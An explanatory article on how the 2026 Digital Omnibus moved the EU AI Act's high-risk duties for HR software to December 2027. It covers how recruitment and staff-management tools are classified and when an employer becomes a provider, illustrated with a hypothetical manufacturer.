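# What the 2026 delay of the EU AI Act means for employers using AI in hiring and HR

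## The AI Act, HR software and the delay agreed in May 2026

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. As an EU regulation, it binds companies in every member state directly. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages over several years. The heaviest duties concern "high-risk" AI, which includes much of the software employers use to recruit, assess and manage staff. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) took effect and moved the start for HR software to 2 December 2027. This amending law is usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, or simply the Omnibus.

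In 2025, 20% of EU businesses with ten or more employees used AI, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, reported in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The share ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. These figures cover AI used for any purpose, so by the same count the share of employers using it to hire or manage people must be smaller, though it is hard to tell by how much. The most common use, at 11.8% of businesses, was analysing written language, which includes both screening CVs and sorting customer emails. The count may also miss employers that rent recruitment software with a ranking feature and don't realise they are using AI.

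### Risk classes and roles

The Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It bans some practices outright, including the use of AI to infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical and safety purposes. High-risk systems are legal only if they meet strict conditions on data, documentation, human oversight and robustness. Other systems must meet transparency rules. For example, people who deal with a chatbot must be able to know that it is a machine. The remaining systems, such as spam filters, pose minimal or no risk. They carry one light duty, to support the AI literacy of staff, which applies to every AI system that a company provides or uses at work. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a short guide to the law's timetable, is therefore nearly right to label this class "not regulated". A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the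 large models behind assistants such as ChatGPT, and places duties on the companies that build them.

The Act can class an AI system as high-risk for two reasons. The first is that the system is part of a product, such as a lift or a toy, already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The second is that it is used in a sensitive area listed in Annex III. These areas include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, migration and border control, and point 4 covers employment and the management of workers. When HR software is high-risk, it is almost always for this second reason.

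The legislators explained in recital 57 of the AI Act why employment is on the list. Systems that help to decide who is hired, promoted or dismissed can appreciably affect a person's career prospects and livelihood. They can also perpetuate past discrimination, for example against women, older applicants, disabled people or ethnic minorities, and systems that monitor staff can erode privacy. The *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the European Commission's draft of the Omnibus, includes workers' right to fair and just working conditions among the rights that the Act should advance. The classification depends on what is at stake for the person and hardly at all on how technically sophisticated the system is. A simple tool that ranks CVs can therefore be in the same class as AI for border control, while a far more capable system that writes marketing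 copy is not.

The AI Act assigns duties according to two roles. The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority in its work. When a software company sells a CV-ranking service and a factory owner uses it to fill vacancies, the software company is the provider and the factory owner is the deployer. Providers have more duties because they must design, test and document the system, while deployers are responsible for how they use it. Employers are usually deployers, but some things they do with a tool can make them providers.

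### An example employer

Take a manufacturer with 2,000 staff in Germany and Ireland and an annual turnover of €400 million. The company is an invention, but nothing about it is exotic. It uses AI in five places:

- a CV-ranking service, bought in 2025, which puts applications in order for recruiters
- a chatbot that answers applicants' questions and books interviews
- a tool that allocates shifts and draws on individual performance data to do so
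- a performance dashboard for managers
- a general AI assistant, with which managers summarise applications

Nobody chose the last of these as HR software. The purchase date of the first matters because a legacy rule exempts some systems already on the market when the high-risk duties start. The exemption lasts until a system's design changes significantly.

The Act has always made concessions to small and medium-sized enterprises, and the Omnibus extends several of them to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees. The company, a manufacturer with 2,000 staff, is too large to qualify under either category. It also operates in two countries, so it must deal with two national systems of supervision.

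### Late standards and late authorities

The EU set the original date of 2 August 2026 on the assumption that technical standards for companies building high-risk systems and national authorities to supervise the law would be in place by then, but both were late.

The standards matter because the Act's requirements are general. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that turns them into something an engineer can check. Once the EU's Official Journal cites it, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply. In May 2023 the Commission asked the two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for a set of these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. The first standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, came out only in October 2026, when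 the rest were still in development.

National governments were behind as well. They had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the Act, and many missed the deadline, according to Hanane Taidi of the TIC Council, a trade body for testing and certification companies (quoted in Euronews, 2025). Taidi complained that without these authorities no assessment body could get official recognition, so the system could not fully work. That matters less for HR software, because biometric systems are the only Annex III use that currently involves outside assessment bodies, according to recital 43 of the Omnibus. Employers and vendors of recruitment software instead lacked the standards and, in many countries, a regulator to ask.

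### From a moving date to a fixed one

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk duties. The duties for Annex III systems would start six months after the Commission issued a decision confirming that standards, guidelines or other support tools were available, or on 2 December 2027 if no decision came in time. For AI built into regulated products, the interval was twelve months and the latest date was 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that several business groups had asked for a later start, while campaign groups and citizens who responded to the Commission's consultation disputed the need for one.

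Under this mechanism, an employer could not have put the start date in its calendar, or in a contract with a vendor, until the Commission had decided that the standards were ready. If the Commission had confirmed this on 1 February 2027, the manufacturer's duties would have started at the beginning of August, with six months' notice. A decision after 2 June 2027 would have changed nothing, because the latest date would have arrived first. Business groups disagreed about the mechanism. Niestadt reports that SMEunited, which represents small firms, wanted the link to standards, while the technology association CCIA Europe asked for fixed dates.

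The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which is made up of ministers from the national governments, must both agree to an EU law of this kind. The Council settled its negotiating position on 13 March 2026. Five days later Parliament's two lead committees adopted theirs, which included fixed dates, by 101 votes to 9 with 8 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. By late April the two sides had agreed on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems.

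Negotiators still failed to agree when they met on 28 April, and gave up after twelve hours, early on the 29th. Jedidiah Bracy, in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*, writes that the talks broke down over AI inside products such as medical devices and toys, because Parliament wanted to leave more of it to each sector's safety laws and the Council resisted. The dispute did not concern recruitment or staff management, but the same bill contained the new date for HR software. Without the bill, employers' duties would have applied from the old date of 2 August 2026, sixteen months earlier. Employers faced that possibility for a little over a week.

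The negotiators reached a provisional deal, the May agreement, on 7 May. It dropped the Commission's mechanism and fixed the two dates. The Commission's announcement, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), listed employment among the areas where the rules would start on 2 December 2027. Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release, *AI Act*. The Council adopted it on 29 June, and the presidents of both institutions signed it on 8 July. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July.

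Some sources give different dates for these events. The European Parliamentary Research Service puts the adoption of the Omnibus on 29 May 2026, but the Official Journal dates the two votes 16 June and 29 June. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, the press release on the Council's own vote, lists the proposal under 17 November 2025 and the May agreement under 6 May, but the proposal is dated 19 November. Law-firm notes from the spring and early summer need the same care. In *The Digital AI Omnibus*, a DLA Piper note dated 30 June, Barbara Angene (2026) still treated the delay as something that might not happen. That warning was reasonable for most of June, but the Council had adopted the law on 29 June.

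### The legislators' reasons

The European Parliament and Council explained in recitals 2 and 40 of the Omnibus that they agreed to the delay because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready on time. They argued that keeping the original date would have raised compliance costs by more than the benefit of keeping it. They chose fixed dates to provide legal certainty and told the Commission to have the supporting material ready in good time.

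These reasons concern readiness. In them, the legislators do not suggest that AI in hiring turned out to be less risky than they had thought in 2024, and recital 2 refers to easing compliance without reducing the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. The reasons also mostly concern providers, who need standards to build to. An employer that only uses such tools benefits indirectly, because its vendors have longer to produce the documentation and instructions it will rely on.

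The two members who steered the bill through Parliament described the result differently. Arba Kokalari spoke of "pressing the pause button on the AI Act", while Michael McNamara spoke of extending certain timelines but preserving the Act's architecture. McNamara's description fits the text better. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) likewise warned organisations against reading the Omnibus as a broad pause.

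### What moved and what did not

For Annex III uses, including employment, the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems (Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3) now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. These rules cover how systems are classified, the requirements they must meet, and the duties of providers and deployers. Annex III itself did not change, so it still lists the same HR uses. The bans on certain practices, in force since 2 February 2025, still apply, as does the duty on AI literacy, in a softer form. Most of the Act's remaining provisions started on 2 August 2026 as planned. They include the duty to let people know that they are dealing with a chatbot, which matters immediately to the manufacturer with the interview-booking bot. Under the Omnibus, the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, still applies to all these tools. The Commission has proposed amending data protection law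 separately, and Parliament was still working on that proposal when it passed the Omnibus in June.

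## Deciding which HR tools are high-risk

An employer cannot prepare for December 2027 until it knows which AI systems it uses and which of them are high-risk. Whether an Annex III system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. The provider therefore classifies the system, but the employer has good reason to check the classification. If the provider wrongly classifies a system as not high-risk, the employer will be using it without the instructions and documentation it needs to meet its own duties.

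The fullest guidance on which HR tools are high-risk is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission published the draft for consultation on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the deadline in the Act, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The guidelines will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *Employment Spotlight*, considers them the best indication so far of how the Commission and national regulators are likely to approach classification. The Omnibus left Annex III and the exception in Article 6(3) unchanged, so the draft still fits the law in force. Its examples could change before adoption, so an employer that relies on them should note which version it used.

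### The inventory

A useful inventory has one entry per tool, and each entry records:

- the vendor, the product and the features that use AI
- the purpose that the vendor states in its instructions, terms and sales material
- what staff actually do with the tool, and at what point in hiring or management
- the personal data that goes in, and any score, ranking, label or recommendation about a person that comes out
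- who sees the output and what they decide next
- the other systems that the tool exchanges data with
- when the vendor first sold it in the EU, when the employer started using it, and in which countries
- the vendor's own classification, and any exception it claims

A tool's stated purpose and its actual use need separate lines because they can differ, and the difference can affect both the tool's classification and the employer's role.

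The European Commission would treat several AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. Otherwise, a vendor could split a high-risk system into parts that look harmless. A module that only extracts data from CVs might be exempt on its own, but not as part of a system that then ranks the applicants. The same approach would apply to AI agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

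Some entries will fall outside the Act because the software is not AI. The Act covers systems that infer from their input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. An online form that rejects everyone without a driving licence probably does not infer anything, because a person wrote the rule in advance.

AI features in ordinary HR software are easy to miss because updates often add them. A company that bought an applicant database in 2021 may find five years later that it has a "suggested candidates" panel, without having signed a new contract. Purchasing records list the product but not features added later. HR may also know little about software that another department bought, such as a shift planner in production.

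Staff use of general chatbots leaves even less trace. A manager can paste two CVs into a free account and ask which applicant looks stronger without generating an invoice. Asking managers whether they "use AI for recruitment" will miss some of this use, since many would not describe it that way. Employers will learn more by asking managers what they do with applications and appraisals from day to day, and by asking vendors in writing which features use AI and which of those are active.

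### Recruitment and selection: point 4(a)

Point 4(a) of Annex III covers AI systems for "the recruitment or selection of natural persons", meaning individual people. It gives three examples: placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. The examples follow the words "in particular", so other recruitment uses can count too.

The European Commission takes "recruitment" to begin before anyone applies, when a recruiter searches databases or social media for possible candidates, and to end when the parties conclude a contract. It can include checks on people hired only provisionally. "Selection" overlaps with recruitment but also covers freelancers and other self-employed people, whom a company chooses without recruiting them in the strict sense. To be covered, a tool must affect the substance of either process. A tool that monitors the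 employer's reputation online relates to hiring but is not covered, because it selects nobody.

A *targeted job advertisement* must concern an actual vacancy, so general promotion of the company as a good place to work does not qualify. Showing a vacancy to social media users selected by age, browsing habits or professional background counts as targeting, because the selection determines who learns about the job. Placing the same advertisement on a welding website to reach welders does not count, because anyone who visits the site can see it.

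A tool can fall under the phrase *analyse and filter job applications* without doing both. The Commission regards analysis as filtering in practice once it produces a suitability score, or a competence profile that affects who reaches the shortlist. Converting file formats and sorting degrees into standard categories are merely descriptive tasks.

A tool *evaluates candidates* if it assesses their suitability, merit or potential in any form, including a score, a ranking or a written judgement. A tool that "appreciably influences the decision-making process" counts, even if it does not determine who gets the job. Software that only displays an applicant's employment history unaltered may not count.

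Two of the Commission's examples are tools that write job descriptions. The first turns a recruiter's fixed list of tasks and qualifications into readable text. It may have a recruitment use, but it is exempt because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The second works out the necessary qualifications itself from a general description of the post, and it is high-risk. The two might look the same on screen, but the second helps set the job's requirements, which largely determine who can be hired. If it derives those requirements from past hiring, it may repeat past discrimination.

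The Commission also leaves out tools that jobseekers use for themselves, such as one that tailors a CV to a vacancy. These may well affect who gets an interview, but applicants, not employers, control them.

### Managing staff: point 4(b)

Point 4(b) applies once a person is working for the company, whether as an employee or in a comparable self-employed position. It covers decisions about terms of work, promotion, termination and task allocation, as well as monitoring and evaluation.

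The European Commission interprets *decisions affecting terms of work-related relationships* to include cases where a manager formally decides but relies significantly on the system's output. A failure to act can also be a decision. "Terms" are the fundamental elements without which one side might not have agreed to the relationship, such as pay, working time, leave and rest periods. Refusing a leave request or significantly changing someone's regular hours is serious enough to count, but assigning office space or setting the lunch break within a shift is not.

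*Promotion* includes a rise in grade, responsibility or pay. *Termination* includes dismissal, redundancy and an AI-driven decision not to renew a fixed-term contract. One of the Commission's examples is a tutoring platform that combines student ratings, completed lessons and punctuality into a score. If a tutor stays below 4 out of 5 for three weeks, the system suspends the account for a month, then closes it permanently if the ratings do not recover. The tutor is self-employed, but the effect is the same as dismissal. By contrast, a tool that reminds a manager that a fixed-term contract is about to expire is exempt, provided it suggests no decision, because the contract determines the outcome.

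A tool counts as one that *allocates tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics* if it uses any of punctuality, responsiveness, reliability or performance ratings to assign work. Using availability, a required licence or distance from the job generally doesn't count, unless these are proxies for a characteristic such as nationality or ethnicity. The Commission reasons that task allocation affects careers. In its example, a law firm's system assigns client matters according to associates' billing hours, speed and replies to emails, and associates who receive only routine work may never qualify for promotion.

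The last phrase covers systems *to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour* of workers. The Commission reads "monitor and evaluate" as "monitor or evaluate", so a system that systematically monitors workers is covered even if it doesn't evaluate anyone or change their pay or hours. That is a broad reading, and a court could take the "and" more literally. Performance includes the quantity and quality of work, and behaviour ranges from punctuality to dealings with colleagues.

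Monitoring tools that are not high-risk include those an employer uses exclusively to meet a legal obligation, to protect health and safety, or to protect property. Tools that support workers and report only to them are also excluded. For example, the exclusion covers a tool that warns a worker that an email is going to the wrong address, but not if the tool also copies the warning to a manager. AI that infers emotions at work is usually banned outright rather than regulated as high-risk.

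### The four grounds of the Article 6(3) exception

A tool with an Annex III use can be exempt from the high-risk class if it meets one of the four grounds in Article 6(3). Legislators reasoned that such tools do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Only the provider can claim the exemption, so an employer that only uses a tool must rely on its vendor to claim it.

The European Commission gives at least one employment example for each ground:

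| Ground | Example of an exempt HR tool | Where the ground stops |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Narrow procedural task | Books interviews from the calendars of recruiters and candidates | Scoring, ranking, or marking material as more or less useful |
| (b) Improving the result of a completed human activity | Polishes the wording of a promotion report after the manager has decided | Producing a materially different result |
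| (c) Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Audits anonymised records of past hiring for bias | Proposing a new assessment, or influencing the old one without proper human review |
| (d) Preparatory task | Compiles attendance records that staff entered themselves into a monthly report | Recommending or evaluating anything in the individual case |

A tool needs to meet only one ground to qualify for the exception, and the provider does not have to show separately that the tool is safe. But the Commission wants each ground read narrowly, because an exception removes protection for fundamental rights. It also wants the grounds read in light of the principle that the tool should not materially influence the decision. So a product designed to fit the literal wording of a ground may still not qualify.

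The draft still leaves the boundary between grounds (a) and (d) unclear. The Commission exempts a tool that organises CVs in a searchable database and calls this a narrow procedural task, which is ground (a), but cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks, which is ground (d). The tool is exempt either way, but the slip would matter to a vendor that has to state which ground it relies on.

### Tools that only inform a human decision

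The European Commission says an HR tool can be high-risk even if a recruiter always has the final say. Human involvement does not change a system's purpose, so it does not affect whether the system has an Annex III use. It can help to show that a task is narrow or preparatory, but a provider cannot obtain the exception for such tasks simply by requiring human sign-off. The Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so oversight can hardly be a reason not to classify a system as high-risk.

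A tool may count as preparatory if it gives the decision-maker general background, such as the relevant legal provisions or internal guidelines, but not if it makes a specific recommendation or evaluates the individual case. In the Commission's main recruitment example, a system that ranks applicants is high-risk because recruiters use the ranking as a primary input to their decision, even though they are free to review, override or supplement the ranking. The law firm DLA Piper, in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, likewise says the key issue is whether the tool materially influences the decision, even where a manager remains formally responsible.

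This is probably the soundest part of the draft. Suppose 400 people apply and a recruiter has time to read only the top 30 applications. The recruiter decides whom to invite from those 30, but the ranking has in effect already ruled out the other 370. The draft is less helpful in harder cases, where a tool has less influence on the decision. In different places, the Commission refers to output that "appreciably", "significantly", "heavily" or "materially" affects a decision, but it does not explain whether these words set one threshold or several. It may therefore be unclear whether a tool is high-risk when a recruiter reads every application in full and glances at the score afterwards.

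### Why profiling defeats the exception

Under the last part of Article 6(3), a system with an Annex III use is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets one of the four grounds for exemption. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour.

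For HR tools the first two elements are nearly always present, since AI is automated and CVs and staff records contain personal data. The classification therefore depends on whether the tool evaluates people. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling if it involves no prediction, assessment or judgement about them, but using the same data to estimate who is likely to leave within a year is profiling.

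A system can lose the exception by profiling people other than those it helps to select. In an example from the European Commission, a tool looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions by evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics. Ground (c) might otherwise cover the tool, but it loses the exception because it profiles the recruiters.

Few HR tools that score or rank individuals can therefore be exempt. But profiling makes a system high-risk only if the system also has a use listed in Annex III. For example, a web shop that predicts what its customers will buy is profiling them, but Annex III does not list that use.

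### Documenting and registering an exception

A provider that claims the exception must document its assessment before it puts the system on the market or into service. The European Commission expects this record to describe the system's intended purpose, explain why that use falls under Annex III, state which ground for the exception applies and why, and explain why the system does not profile anyone. The market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, can ask for the record at any time. The provider must also register the system in an EU database.

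The Commission proposed abolishing this registration in November 2025. Parliament and the Council kept it because, according to recital 22 of the Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, it remains crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. But they shortened the form, so providers no longer have to summarise why the exception applies or list the member states where the system is available. Providers must still enter the other items on the original list, which the civil-liberties organisation Statewatch reproduces in *Annex II*: contact details, the product's name, its intended purpose, the ground they rely on, and whether the system is still on the market or in use.

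The missing summary is a loss for employers, whom the Commission encourages to check the database when they buy a tool. The entry will only show, for instance, that the vendor claims the tool performs a preparatory task. The vendor will not have to explain there how a product that sorts applicants could be preparatory. The full assessment would include that explanation, but under the Act only authorities, not customers, have the right to demand it. An employer that wants to see it should ask before signing the contract. Until the classification rules start in December 2027, a tool's absence from the database proves little either way.

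If an authority disagrees with the vendor's classification, it can order the vendor to bring the system into compliance, and it can fine a vendor that misclassified a system to get around the rules. If the exception is valid, neither the vendor nor the employer has the Act's high-risk duties for that tool. Other laws still apply, and Faegre Drinker warns in *Draft Commission guidelines on high risk AI* that workforce tools can create employment-law risks wherever their output influences decisions about staff.

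### The manufacturer's five tools

**The CV-ranking service** is high-risk. It analyses applications and evaluates candidates, and the European Commission describes almost the same product in its first example under point 4(a). The exception does not apply, because ranking applicants involves evaluating each one and also amounts to profiling. The service would remain high-risk even if recruiters promised to ignore the ranking, since the vendor would still intend it to evaluate candidates. If the vendor offered a version intended only to organise CVs in a searchable database, that version would not be high-risk.

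**The applicant chatbot** is not high-risk in its present form. Booking interviews is part of recruitment, but the Commission accepts it as a narrow procedural task, even where the tool also records that a candidate needs a sign language interpreter. Answering general questions about a vacancy does not assess the person asking. The vendor must still document and register the exception. The chatbot would become high-risk if it asked screening questions and sorted applicants by their answers. It would also become high-risk if it passed those answers to the CV-ranking service to help with the ranking, because the two tools would then count as one system.

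**The shift tool** is high-risk because it uses individual performance data. The Commission's closest example is a scheduler in a retail or logistics company that ranks workers by punctuality, no-shows and ratings. The highest-ranked workers get the most important shifts, while the others may get fewer shifts and lower variable pay. If the manufacturer's vendor removed the performance data and relied only on availability and qualifications such as a forklift licence, the tool would no longer allocate tasks by behaviour. It might still fall within point 4(b) if it significantly changes people's regular hours, because working time is one of the terms of employment. The Commission does not explain how its two passages on these points fit together.

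**The performance dashboard** is high-risk if it rates or compares individual employees for their managers, as most people would expect it to. Point 4(b) covers this directly, and rating people's work is profiling. The classification depends on what appears on the screen. If the dashboard only showed records that staff had entered themselves, with no scores, flags or recommendations, it would resemble the exempt attendance report. It would no longer resemble that report if it showed even a warning symbol beside an employee's name.

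**The general AI assistant** is the hardest tool to classify, and the European Commission's employment examples do not include one that summarises applications. The general part of the Commission's draft would treat a general tool as high-risk if the provider presents it as suitable for all sorts of work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding hiring in the terms of service would not help a vendor whose advertising shows the assistant comparing CVs. Vendors can argue that the Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose from its reasonably foreseeable misuse, whereas the Commission uses what is foreseeable to help establish what the provider intended. If this part stays in the final version, many general assistants will be high-risk unless their vendors clearly rule out uses such as hiring.

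A summary that lists every applicant's qualifications under the same headings looks preparatory, but one that picks out strengths and weaknesses, or comments on who would suit the job, evaluates the applicant. A manager can get from the first to the second with a single follow-up question, so the manufacturer would be wise to treat this use as high-risk for now. That would change if the vendor consistently excluded recruitment in all its materials and managers also stopped using the assistant on applications. If the vendor excludes recruitment but managers keep using the assistant for it, the manufacturer may have changed the tool's purpose and taken on the duties of a provider.

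## Deciding whether the employer is a deployer or a provider

An employer that knows which of its tools are high-risk must then work out its own role for each of them. One company can be the deployer of a ranking service it rents and the provider of a shift planner its own engineers wrote. The provider has far more to do. From 2 December 2027, the provider of a high-risk HR tool must:

- identify and reduce the system's risks throughout its life
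- check the training and test data, including for bias
- write technical documentation from which an authority can judge whether the system complies
- design the system to keep logs, allow human oversight, and be accurate, robust and secure
- give deployers instructions for use
- run a quality management system
- carry out a conformity assessment, which is a check against all these requirements, and register the system in the EU database
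- monitor the system in use and report serious incidents

The provider of an HR tool carries out the conformity assessment itself and is responsible for the result. A deployer has fewer duties, mainly to follow the provider's instructions, have competent people oversee the tool, and inform affected workers and applicants. A company that builds and uses a tool has both sets of duties.

The manufacturer would struggle to meet the provider's duties for software it did not write. For instance, it would have to document how a language model's developer chose the training data, but few developers disclose this in detail. The manufacturer is also too large to use the simplified documentation form planned for smaller companies under the Omnibus.

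### Building a tool in-house

Providers include companies that put a system into service under their own name. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) points out that "putting into service" covers supply for a company's own use, so a tool used only inside the company still has a provider. If the manufacturer's data team wrote a program to predict which applicants would stay longest, the manufacturer would be its provider. That would still be true if the manufacturer paid a consultancy to write the code, as long as the program ran under the manufacturer's name.

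A provider has heavy obligations only if the tool is high-risk. *EU AI Act Unpacked #22*, by the law firm Freshfields, describes a hypothetical employer that gives a general chatbot its internal policies and launches it as an "AI Assistant" for staff questions. If the tool carries the employer's own name, the employer could be its provider. But explaining the holiday policy is not a high-risk use, so the list above would not apply.

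### Putting its own name on a bought tool

A company that only bought a system can also become its provider. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the Commission's online version of the amended text, lists three situations in which this happens in paragraph 1. The simplest is when the company puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market.

An employer could do this without noticing, since recruitment software often lets customers show their own logo to applicants. The Act does not specify whether a logo on the application page is enough. The employer can reduce the risk by agreeing in writing that the vendor keeps the provider's duties, which Article 25(1)(a) allows. This option is not available if the employer modifies a tool or changes its purpose. The manufacturer can safely put its logo on the interview-booking chatbot, because this rule applies only to high-risk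 systems.

### Substantially modifying a high-risk tool

An employer that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk tool becomes its provider. A modification is substantial if the initial conformity assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the tool.

Schnurr gives the example of a retailer whose vendor assessed a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department starts using it to evaluate staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Together, these changes are likely to be a substantial modification.

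Smaller changes are harder to judge. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies, retrain it regularly on the latest twelve months of applications, or lower the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's own settings page. Schnurr does not settle any of these cases. Each change could alter who reaches the shortlist, but the vendor may have allowed for it in the conformity assessment. If the assessment covers every kind of vacancy and a stated range of settings, customers can adjust the tool within those limits, but a narrow assessment leaves the risk with them. Employers should therefore ask the vendor for the assessment's limits in writing before they change anything.

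If the vendor makes the change, for example by replacing the underlying language model, the vendor remains the provider and must decide whether the system needs a new conformity assessment. But the manufacturer's CV-ranking service may have no earlier assessment to compare a change with, because the vendor sold it in 2025, before assessments were compulsory. In June 2026 the AI Office, the Commission's unit for the AI Act, was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

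### Giving a general tool a high-risk purpose

In the remaining situation in Article 25(1), an employer becomes a provider by changing the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk. This requires no technical change to the system.

In another of Schnurr's examples, a company licenses a general AI system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the system a job description and a batch of CVs with a prepared prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. This makes the company the provider of a high-risk system, even though it didn't modify the model. The manufacturer would probably become a provider too if it set up its chatbot to ask screening questions and sort applicants by their answers.

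### The help a new provider can demand

A new provider needs information that only the original provider has. Under Article 25(2), the original provider ceases to be the provider of that specific system but must cooperate closely with its successor. The Act already contained this duty in general terms. In the Omnibus, the European Union spelled out what it includes where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with the provider's duties
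- information about the system's known limitations and the ways in which it fails
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

Because Article 25 also protects trade secrets, vendors and customers may still disagree about how much documentation is "sufficient".

The vendor owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. That is fair to a company that sells a writing assistant and never offered it for hiring. But a customer that uses the assistant for hiring is still a provider under Article 25(1), and must meet a provider's duties without the vendor's help.

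The exemption is drafted a little oddly, because it cancels the whole paragraph, including the sentence under which the vendor stops being the provider. The legislators probably meant to remove only the duty to help, since that is the only consequence they mention, but the employer keeps its own duties on either reading.

Article 25(4) may offer another way to get help. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. During the Omnibus negotiations, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to extend cooperation duties to the developers of general-purpose models. The final Article 25(4) explicitly names AI models and contains no exemption for suppliers that forbid high-risk use.

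Schnurr (2026) argues in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that suppliers should be able to rule out such use here too, unless their marketing or conduct shows that they accepted it. Schnurr's concern is that duties meant for high-risk AI could otherwise spread to ordinary digital services. Microsoft, which would benefit from this reading, was among the companies that supported or gave input to the series in which the paper appeared. Schnurr wrote before the final text was available. In July the legislators amended both paragraphs but kept the exemption in only one, which is a fairly strong argument against reading it into the other.

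### Vendor terms that forbid use in hiring

Suppose the terms of the manufacturer's general assistant forbid customers from using it to evaluate job applicants. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) stresses that the terms alone do not determine the tool's purpose, so the effect of the ban depends on whether the rest of the vendor's material is consistent with it.

If the vendor consistently excludes hiring from the assistant's permitted uses, an employer that ranks applicants with it breaks its contract, risks taking on the provider's duties and has no right to the vendor's help under Article 25(2). An employer that took on those duties would have to assess a system whose workings it cannot inspect, and would find it very hard to keep using the assistant this way lawfully.

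If the vendor also advertises the assistant to recruiters, the vendor is probably the provider of a high-risk system, and the employer remains a deployer. That is better for the employer, but the vendor will deny that its product is high-risk, so it will not have prepared the instructions a deployer needs. The employer may have to wait for an authority to decide whether the product is high-risk.

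The wording and placement of the ban may also matter. Schnurr wants guidance on both, and on whether a vendor must back up its ban with technical safeguards. It is also unclear whether a ban too weak to keep a product out of the high-risk class could still be clear enough to release the vendor from its duty to help.

An employer that wants to use a tool in hiring should look for a clause in which the vendor offers the product for recruitment and accepts the role of provider. Morgan Lewis' *Changes to EU AI Act Deadlines* (2026) recommends asking HR vendors for their compliance plans and checking how the contract divides the risk. If a contract runs past December 2027, both are worth doing before renewal.

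### Group companies and recruitment agencies

Because a corporate group is not a legal person, the Act assigns roles to the companies in it separately. Suppose the manufacturer's Irish plant belongs to a subsidiary. If the German parent rents the shift tool and Irish managers plan shifts with it, the subsidiary is a deployer. The parent is probably one too if it sets the tool's rules or acts on its results. If the parent builds the tool and supplies it under its own name, the parent is the provider and the subsidiary is a deployer, even if the subsidiary pays nothing for it. The subsidiary could also become a provider by substantially modifying the tool.

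The Omnibus refers to companies within "the same undertaking" when it sets out who supervises them. Recital 31 gives the AI Office exclusive supervision, with some exceptions, over systems whose provider belongs to the same undertaking as the developer of the underlying general-purpose model. This supervision extends to deployers within that undertaking. Other deployers, such as the manufacturer, stay under national supervision even if the AI Office supervises their vendor.

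A recruitment agency that ranks candidates with a rented tool is its deployer. If the agency built the tool, it is also the provider. A client that receives three names and no scores is probably neither, because it does not use the AI system under its own authority. If the client logs in to the agency's platform, sets the criteria and reads the scores, both companies may be deployers. The Act has no detailed rules for dividing the duties between them, so their contract should state who oversees the tool, who keeps the logs and who informs applicants.

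### Employers outside the EU

A provider that puts a system on the EU market must meet the Act's obligations wherever it is based, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. An American vendor therefore cannot pass the provider's role to its European customers just because it has no office in Europe.

The Act also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union" (Article 2(1)(c), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*). The Omnibus did not change this rule. An employer is covered if its recruiters in Chicago use AI to rank applicants for a job in Dublin and send the shortlist to the Irish manager, but not if they rank applicants for a job in Chicago and nobody in the EU uses the result.

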